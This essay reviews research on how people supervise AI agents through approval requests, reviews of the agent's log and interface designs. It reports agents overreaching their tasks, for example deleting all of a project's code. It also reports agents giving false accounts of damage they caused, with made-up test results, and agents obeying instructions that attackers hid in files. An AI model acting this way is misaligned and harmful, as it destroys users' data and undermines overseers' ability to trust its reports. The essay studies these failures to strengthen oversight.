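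Simon Willison, a developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, found the general conclusion convincing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he says that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is clearly not going to keep them safe. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, but not of the tester study. No independent team appears to have published a replication of that study.

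The closest independent experiments are much smaller and address different questions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test in which 80 volunteers used four designs for approval requests. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the experiment can't show what happens after 50.

### Do rejected plans show care?

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, so they don't approve everything an agent proposes. But a user can reject a plan because it is dangerous, because it would build the wrong thing, or because they have thought of a better approach. Only the first reason has much to do with stopping harmful actions.

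Developers' accounts suggest that they intervene more often because they disagree with the work than because an action looks dangerous. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Changing more than the developer asked for is a form of overreach, so intervening over the work can still prevent harm.

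Records of real sessions also show that users often intervene over plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. About 69% came from Claude Code and the rest from other agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Agents' requests to start work after finishing a plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but were the last step before 14.7% of user interruptions.

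Plans also differ from permission requests in ways that favour closer reading. They arrive less often, so users have less chance to habituate. They describe the work in ordinary language, and they often need changes, so users have no reason to learn that the answer is always "yes". The gap between 39% and 3% therefore fits both habituation and a learned rule. To find out whether users read plans for danger, researchers would have to plant a harmful step in some of them and count how many users notice it.

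### Evidence from other agents and surveys

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, according to labels assigned by a language model. These users were clearly paying attention to the results. But both figures are percentages of conversation turns, not of approval requests, so they neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's 97%.

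The sample is also limited to early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. Sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced may be missing.

Users may start reviewing an agent's results instead of its requests. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This may be sensible for mistakes in code, which the programmer can still correct. It offers little protection against a command that deletes data or sends a password to a stranger, because the damage may be done before the programmer interrupts.

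Surveys suggest that people relax their checks selectively. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Yet 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These answers fit a learned rule with exceptions better than a general loss of attention. But they are self-reports, and the pilots who "remembered" evidence they had never seen show that such reports can be unreliable.

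Wu and colleagues found weaker signs of selectivity. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one of the seven kinds of action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did, so careful code reviewers were not much more careful with approval requests.

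Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more requests. The survey suggests that informing developers about the risks may not change how they answer requests, though it can't show that awareness makes people careless.

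### Would fewer requests help?

If the number of requests causes the problem, people who receive fewer of them should catch more harmful actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a limited test. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a taxi and answering email. Seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

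| | Approved every action themselves | A model handled the routine actions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
| Overreach among those requests | 7 of 18 | 7 of 10 |
| Overreach that participants blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

Participants in Yan's experiment who answered all 18 requests blocked overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. Overreach was common in the experiment, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. We would expect this difference if people miss rare targets or learn to say yes. But Yan's participants also had plain descriptions of each action, a clearly stated task and a session of about 11 minutes, any of which could have helped them.

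The comparison between groups in Yan's experiment is less encouraging. The second group received ten requests instead of eighteen, and most of the ten were overreach, yet it blocked no more than the first group. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, in which case receiving fewer could not have reduced fatigue. Participants also had little time to notice how common overreach was. Cutting hundreds of requests a day might therefore still help, but the result does show that people can approve many unwanted actions without being worn down first.

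Many users have already turned approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports cover only problems, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files, so even a well-rested reviewer could have approved it.

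## What reviewers of software agents can see and what they approve

Even an alert reviewer can judge only what they know about. An approval is informed if the reviewer can tell what the action will do, whether the task calls for it, and whether they could undo it. A programmer who lets an agent delete the `build-cache` folder gives informed approval if they know which files are in it, that the task was to free disk space, and that the next build will recreate the files. A programmer who knows only the folder's name may also be right to approve the deletion, but only by luck.

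Nobody can foresee every effect of a command, so being informed can't require complete knowledge. A workable standard is that the reviewer knows enough that looking further would be unlikely to change their answer. A routine test run may require very little knowledge, while deleting the only copy of a colleague's results requires a great deal. An informed reviewer can still decide badly, because the definition doesn't cover how well they use what they know.

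### A short command can run a long script

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 public reports, gives `python3 setup.py` as an example of a request that looks routine. Like `npm test`, it runs a script that the request doesn't show. Suppose `setup.py` has 400 lines that install a package, and line 312 empties a folder of old results. A reviewer who approves the command also approves line 312, and couldn't have discovered it by reading the command more carefully, unlike in Anthropic's test with paid testers, where the danger was in the text of the command.

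Opening the file helps only if the danger is in that file. The same paper describes a project that depends on a malicious package written by outsiders. When the agent runs `cargo build`, which compiles Rust programs, the package's script reads the key the user uses to log in to other computers. The request shows only an ordinary build command. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have to read the code of a package they may not know the project uses.

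Long commands can be uninformative too. When one user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file, Codex requested approval for a small script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. A request that showed the file's name and the new word would have been shorter and clearer. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files, so one answer could allow far more than that one edit.

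Another agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell treats a bare `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. A reviewer who knew the agent meant to delete that file would have seen the name they expected in the command.

Reviewers' accounts of what they check suggest that many would miss such cases. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners before running the survey for their October 2026 study. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 31.8% said they looked at the file named in the request, and 25.2% said they looked at the command or title. Even someone who carefully read a request to run `python3 setup.py` would learn only which file was about to run.

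In the same survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, yet 62.6% said they had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. The interviews suggest how people can hold both views, as several interviewees felt they understood the results they could see but not what the agents did to produce them. One had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

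### What a reviewer can undo

The 290 reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrations of an attack. Among those where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data or another irreversible effect, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. These shares probably overstate lasting damage, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored.

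The reports also show why reversibility is hard to judge from a command. About 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project folder. Programmers often rely on version control, which stores earlier versions of a project's files, but it usually doesn't cover files elsewhere on the computer. It may also leave out project files that the programmer set it to ignore, and those are often the sensitive ones.

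Almost all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access than permission to change a file. Read-only access protects the file from damage, but it can still expose secrets, and a leak can't be undone. Leaked secrets were involved in 17% of the harmful cases in the file reports. Most respondents were stricter about information they knew to be sensitive, and 61.7% said they would never let an agent see it. They can apply that rule only if they know where the sensitive information is, and a request to search a whole folder may not show that the folder contains a password file.

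*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that relies less on predicting an action's effects. It keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files, lists what the agent added, altered or deleted, and lets the user accept or discard the result. The user still has to approve reads of sensitive locations, because discarding changes can't undo a leak. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents used the record of changes to notice and reverse the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would have to catch them in the final review.

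### Overreach and standing rules

Those three tasks depend on whether the agent's assignment called for the change, which a reviewer can't determine from a list of altered files. An agent can overreach, meaning go beyond its assignment, without breaking any permission. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. In 50 of the 290 file reports, the agent did more than its assignment required. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

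Yan's August 2026 experiment with a simulated day also tested whether people stop more overreach when they set rules in advance. Of its 113 participants, the 34 in the first group answered a request for every action, and the 44 in the second answered requests for only the ten actions that a model referred to them. The 35 in the third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, which included looking at information nobody had offered, such as bank transactions, and doing things nobody had requested.

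| Result | Approved every action | Model handled routine actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked about 14 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

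Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them and were asked to approve 199. They approved 133. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Participants had therefore said yes to about 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A $35 ride to the airport was part of the task and a $25 lounge pass wasn't, but both counted as spending money, so "never" would have blocked the ride as well. In the private information category, every action in the script was overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked any part of the task. Participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

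Their high approval rate is harder to explain. When asked to approve overreach, people with standing rules did so 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Part of this difference could arise because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. But even counting the automatic decisions, 60% of overreach went ahead under standing rules. Fewer requests can't be the whole explanation either, because the second group received about as many as the people with standing rules and approved 46% of the overreach. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already protected themselves, but Yan's data can't test that idea.

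Some participants approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being told to. In the standing-rules group, 56 requests matched a question the same person had answered with "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or gone along with the agent. All three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between them, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they stopped.

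The experiment was small, and only 16 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group were assigned at random. Yan added the other 19 later, to bring the group's size closer to the others. Without them, the gap from the first group was 25 points instead of 20, so they don't explain the result, but that comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules. Participants also had no money or files of their own to lose. The four categories may have been too broad for anyone to write good rules, in which case finer ones would have made "ask" less popular.

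### An unrequested call to the airport

The average hides large differences between the seven actions. The last column covers only the people whose rules sent them a request.

| Share who approved the action | Approved every action | Model handled routine actions | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
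| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nobody had asked the agent to call the airport, yet 30 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed it. Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on what made the call wrong. It went beyond the task. But it cost the user nothing, revealed little, and was the kind of thing a considerate human assistant might offer to do. (The airline would be a more usual place to ask.)

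The user also has the authority to extend the task. If they notice that they never asked for the call but decide they want it and approve it, they have authorised a helpful extra, even though the agent overreached by proposing it. Approval isn't informed if the user gives it because they assume the call was already part of the plan, even though the call is just as harmless. A count of approvals doesn't distinguish between these cases.

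Researchers could separate them by asking participants, right after they approved the call, whether they had requested it. They could also offer another group the same call as an optional extra, with an unticked box. If nearly everyone ticked the box, the 88% would mostly reflect what people wanted. If few did, the agent's request probably produced many of the approvals.

I would be misleading to treat the timesheet the same way.

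The agent proposed permanently deleting a file that had nothing to do with the trip, and 12 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it. Informed approval would require remembering what was in the file and whether another copy existed. Because the file was fictional, participants had nothing to remember, and at best they could have refused because they didn't know. The bank transactions and private messages also contained nobody's real secrets, and people may guard their own more carefully.

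How well reviewers seem to perform therefore depends on which overreaching actions the researcher puts in the script. People asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach, or 68% if the airport call is excluded. The two designs still differ without the call. For the other six overreaching actions, people with standing rules approved 61% of the requests they received, while people asked to approve each action approved 32%.

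### Watching the agent work

Letting people watch the whole task might help if a single request shows too little. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. Every task contained one of 16 dark patterns. Participants could pause the recording. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

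In most tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often when they were overseeing the agent. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% with the ticked consent box and from 45% to 82% with confusingly worded questions. The paper says that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates it reports rose in ten, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

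Participants were nevertheless slightly less likely to notice the manipulation when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. "I did not even see other ones," one said about the products the agent had not chosen. Thirteen participants had to guess the agent's reasons, for instance by assuming it had picked the cheapest item.

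Tang and colleagues attribute the better avoidance of dark patterns to caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They lost nothing by stopping, and every task contained a manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often they would have stopped a harmless task. Operator also accounts for some of the improvement, since the researchers had chosen it because it avoided more dark patterns than the five other agents they tested.

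### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what people can learn from an agent's log, the running record of its steps and screenshots. Each study used Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second and third studies, participants judged finished answers rather than actions awaiting approval, so they had the whole record and no reason to fear that a harmful action was about to happen.

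In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks could explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, such as finding the official website, looking up the prices and adding them, and still get a price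 wrong.

In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Every participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
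| Average confidence, out of 7, when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so both extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

Catching the same mistakes 41 seconds sooner would still be useful, but with so few people, the uncertainty range for that saving includes zero. The rise in confidence is also uncertain, but it is the more worrying result if it holds up. Reviewers who feel sure of a wrong answer they accepted probably won't check it again later, as they might if they had some doubt.

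### When the agent writes the account

The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross. The researchers wrote these marks by hand but based them on the agent's log, so participants were using the agent's own account to check its work. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick.

A person who supervises an agent may have only the agent's description of what it found, what it did and what it wants to do next, with no independent evidence to check it against. In medical imaging, software that marks a mammogram can mislead the radiologist, but the radiologist still has the original image, which the software didn't make. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered pizza and side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this although the cart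 contained only two.

The description doesn't have to be dishonest to be useless. Suppose one deletion in 100 would destroy something valuable, and the agent describes the folder as "temporary files". An agent that mistakes a colleague's results for temporary files will describe them that way too, because the same mistake led it to propose the deletion. Evidence changes the odds of harm only if it is more likely in one case than in the other:

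odds of harm afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if the action is harmful ÷ chance of seeing it if the action is safe)

With invented but plausible figures, the agent's description barely changes the risk, while a list of the folder's contents that comes straight from the file system lowers it about tenfold:

| What the reviewer sees | Chance of seeing it if the deletion is safe | Chance of seeing it if the deletion is harmful | Chance of harm afterwards |
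|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description: "temporary files" | 99% | 95% | 0.96% |
| A file list that shows only temporary files | 99% | 10% | 0.10% |

A longer or better-written description wouldn't help if it repeated the same mistake. It might do harm, because participants in the Magentic-UI studies took a reasonable-looking process as a sign that the answer was right.

Agents' accounts of damage they have done are often wrong. Among the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. In the other 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or invented steps for recovering the files. People reported these cases because something had gone wrong, so agents' accounts of ordinary work are probably more accurate, but reviewers are there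 to catch the cases that go wrong.

An outsider can also influence how an agent describes its actions. In 21 of the 290 reports, the agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file, web page or other material it was reading. An attacker who can make an agent propose a harmful command may also be able to make it describe the command as routine maintenance.

Reviewers can protect themselves by checking where each part of a request comes from. The command is what the computer will run, and a program can list the affected files without relying on the agent's description. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. The agent's stated reason is still worth reading because the reviewer can compare it with the task they set. For example, a programmer who doesn't know what is in a folder still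 knows whether they asked for it to be cleared out.

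## Ways to obtain a separate human judgement

Reviewers have information about their own task that an agent may lack, such as whether they asked for a folder to be cleared out. But an approval request already contains an answer, and people may adopt it before they use what they know. Designers can try to get a separate judgement by changing when people see the machine's answer, what they see with it, how they train or how many of them decide. Most experiments on these methods come from medicine, online puzzles and process control, and researchers have tried few of the methods on single actions proposed by an agent.

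### Judging first

One way to keep a machine's answer from influencing a person's judgement is to ask for the person's judgement first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues point out in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) that public bodies usually show the machine's answer first. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official presses one button to confirm the estimate or another to change it. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, and they never have to record a view of their own.

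Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. About half saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, before judging, and the rest saw it afterwards. The estimate was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong estimates made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the estimate first.

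Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task to make people stop and think before they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms of it in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request them.

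| Share of answers with the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Even with cognitive forcing, they did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so cognitive forcing must have reduced accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. This could be a good trade for approval requests, because a needless denial usually does less damage than a harmful action.

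The three forms of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. Waiting takes a lot of time if requests are frequent. A programmer who answers 100 requests a day would lose 50 minutes to 30-second delays.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This suggests that users may resist the designs that protect them best. But when people rated how much they wanted to use the system on a five-point scale, they averaged 3.62 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

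### Experts who judge first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the effect of making a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise them. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%.

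Radiologists reported 71% of the flagged findings when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they judged first. The pull of the flags is easier to see close to the 60% threshold:

| Share of findings that radiologists reported | Saw the AI's output immediately | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence of 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| AI confidence of 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The gap between the rows is 28 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags immediately and 15 for those who judged the X-rays before seeing the flags. The second group rarely changed an answer, so most of their 15-point gap probably reflects differences in the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the flags' effect.

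The eight radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom dispute, judging first was associated with higher accuracy where the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and lower accuracy where it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%, while the AI alone reached 94%. With so few radiologists, chance could explain differences this small.

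Judging first didn't take measurably longer, but radiologists who did so said the AI had helped with 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its output immediately. This difference wasn't statistically significant either.

A newer randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared giving clinicians the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own on diagnostic cases. They scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with no AI. The two orders didn't differ significantly overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians stood to gain, on average, by relying on it. These averages don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

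### When the reviewer has no answer to commit to

A radiologist can diagnose a dog without the software's advice because the question doesn't depend on the software's answer. But a programmer who asked an agent to free some disk space may never have thought about the `build-cache` folder until the request to delete it appeared. Asking the programmer "What would you do next?" before every request would make them do the agent's job. An answer that differed from the agent's proposal also wouldn't show that the agent was wrong, because there are usually several acceptable ways to free disk space.

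The programmer can commit to something narrower, which is what the task permits. Before the agent starts, they might write:

- Free at least 20 gigabytes.
- Delete only files that the next build will recreate, and only inside this project.
- Don't send anything over the network.

The programmer writes a statement of the task before the agent proposes anything, so the agent's proposals can't influence the wording. The interface then shows the statement beside each request, and the programmer decides whether the action fits. Deleting `build-cache` appears to fit, but deleting last month's log files doesn't, so the programmer has to refuse that request or deliberately widen the task.

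This would catch overreach but not every faulty action. If `build-cache` holds the only copy of a colleague's results, deleting it still appears to fit the statement. Before an irreversible action, the programmer could also write down what they expect the folder to contain, then open a file list and compare, treating any unexpected file as a reason to stop.

Support for this method is inferred from the experiments on judging first, and none of the experiments discussed here tested it on an agent. In Yan's experiment on standing rules, participants later approved some of the actions they had ruled out, which is a reason for caution. A statement about one task can be more specific than a rule for a whole day, but it only helps if the person is willing to refuse requests that don't fit it.

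Researchers have begun to study cognitive forcing in settings closer to the use of agents. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to the plans an AI makes for writing tasks. It also notes, from earlier work, that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance or reduce trust. Having to write a statement for every two-minute task would probably be too disruptive, but it seems reasonable before giving an agent access to customer records.

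### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations have often failed to reduce acceptance of wrong advice, and in some experiments they have increased it, although a reviewer who reads an agent's reasons ought to notice when they are bad. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the machine is competent. An explanation also gives people reasons to agree that they might not have found on their own.

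*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that presented AI advice in several ways. The advice was correct 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people agreed with the advice but barely changed how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. For each percentage point increase in acceptance of correct advice, acceptance of incorrect advice rose by 0.88 points. Because most of the advice was correct, agreeing more often still made people more accurate on average. A reviewer who agreed more often in this way would also approve more harmful actions.

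In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, many will skip it and accept the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

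In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance because tracing a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were hard to follow, and people given them did no better than people given no explanation.

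Two further results support the idea that effort and reward matter. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This suggests that an approval request should include evidence that helps the reviewer spot a mistake quickly. A list of the files a command would delete, with other people's files marked, is like the highlighted route. A paragraph explaining why the folder is safe to delete is more like the written directions, because the reviewer has to do most of the checking themselves.

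But the mazes were a favourable test, because the explanation always exposed the mistake. An agent's explanation may repeat the mistake behind its proposal. The closest test with an agent used Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface for Magentic-UI, which didn't help participants catch more wrong answers.

### Training with failures

Telling people that a machine can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who managed faults in a simulated process control system. An automated aid diagnosed the faults. Some participants were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others also saw it make wrong diagnoses during training.

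Participants who had experienced failures later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, but still not all of it. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Participants checked information at every fault but rarely received a wrong diagnosis, so with only 24 people, the experiment could detect a change in checking much more easily than a change in how many people followed a wrong diagnosis.

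An employer could train reviewers in the same way by having them supervise an agent on a copy of a project, where some of its proposals would do damage. The training would need several kinds of failure, because someone who has only seen an agent try to delete the wrong folder may learn to check deletions but still approve an edit that sends passwords to a stranger. Reviewers who have just seen many failures may also deny many good proposals. Both points are inferences, because the evidence for failure training comes from process control, not from supervising agents.

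### Planted test cases

The effect of training may fade as a reviewer answers hundreds of harmless requests, so an employer can keep testing reviewers by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of reviewer or more training.

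Planted harmful requests can be used to measure the false approval rate, and they also make harmful requests less rare. For example, adding ten of them to 1,000 real requests, one of which is harmful, raises the number of harmful requests from 1 to 11. If people miss rare things partly because they are rare, the reviewer should become more likely to catch the real harmful request.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many tests. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted requests, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. A team could combine the results of several reviewers to get more tests, but would then know less about each reviewer.

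Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted request deletes the home directory, they can pass by looking for that one command. A reviewer who denies a real attack might assume it was another test and never report it. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which managers could later use to judge performance. Once reviewers know their score matters, they may try to raise it instead of reviewing well.

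Anthropic's tester experiment shows that planted requests can measure how people review an agent's commands, but it does not show whether regular tests with feedback would improve their reviewing.

### A second reviewer who judges blind

A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's verdict may repeat it. Hiding the first verdict prevents this, but the benefit also depends on how the two verdicts are combined.

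In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this rule using more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis and faked video detection, rather than testing it with real teams.

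The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than having the AI advise one person. It did 10.4 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time without having seen it, probably because those cases were hard for everyone. The rule required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

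This rule would be a bad fit for approval requests. The agent has already voted yes by proposing the action, so one human approval would settle the matter, and a denial would only lead to another chance of approval. Suppose each reviewer allows 20% of harmful proposals and denies 2% of right ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Harmful proposals allowed | Right proposals denied |
|---|---|---|
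| One reviewer decides | 20% | 2% |
| A second reviewer decides if the first one denies | 36% | 0.04% |
| Both reviewers have to approve | 4% | 4% |

Breaking ties makes the false approval rate higher than with one reviewer, while requiring two approvals lowers it from 20% to 4%. The 4% is too low, because reviewers tend to find the same cases hard. If both always missed the same harmful proposals, the rate would stay at 20%.

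Requiring two approvals nearly doubles the work, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions. The second reviewer also has to know enough about the task, and the colleague who knows the project best may be the person who gave the agent its instructions. Even if the second reviewer can't see the first verdict, both reviewers see the agent's proposal, which could influence them both. The experiment with pairs of students in a simulated cockpit didn't test separate approvals, because the students in each pair shared a screen and decided together. None of the studies discussed here tested separate approvals of an agent's actions.

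### Withholding advice when the machine is unsure

A machine can also leave the person to judge alone when it is likely to be wrong. Let *q* be the chance that its advice is right, *G* the accuracy people gain from right advice and *B* the accuracy they lose from wrong advice. Showing the advice improves average accuracy if:

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

which is the same as:

*q* > *B* ÷ (*G* + *B*)

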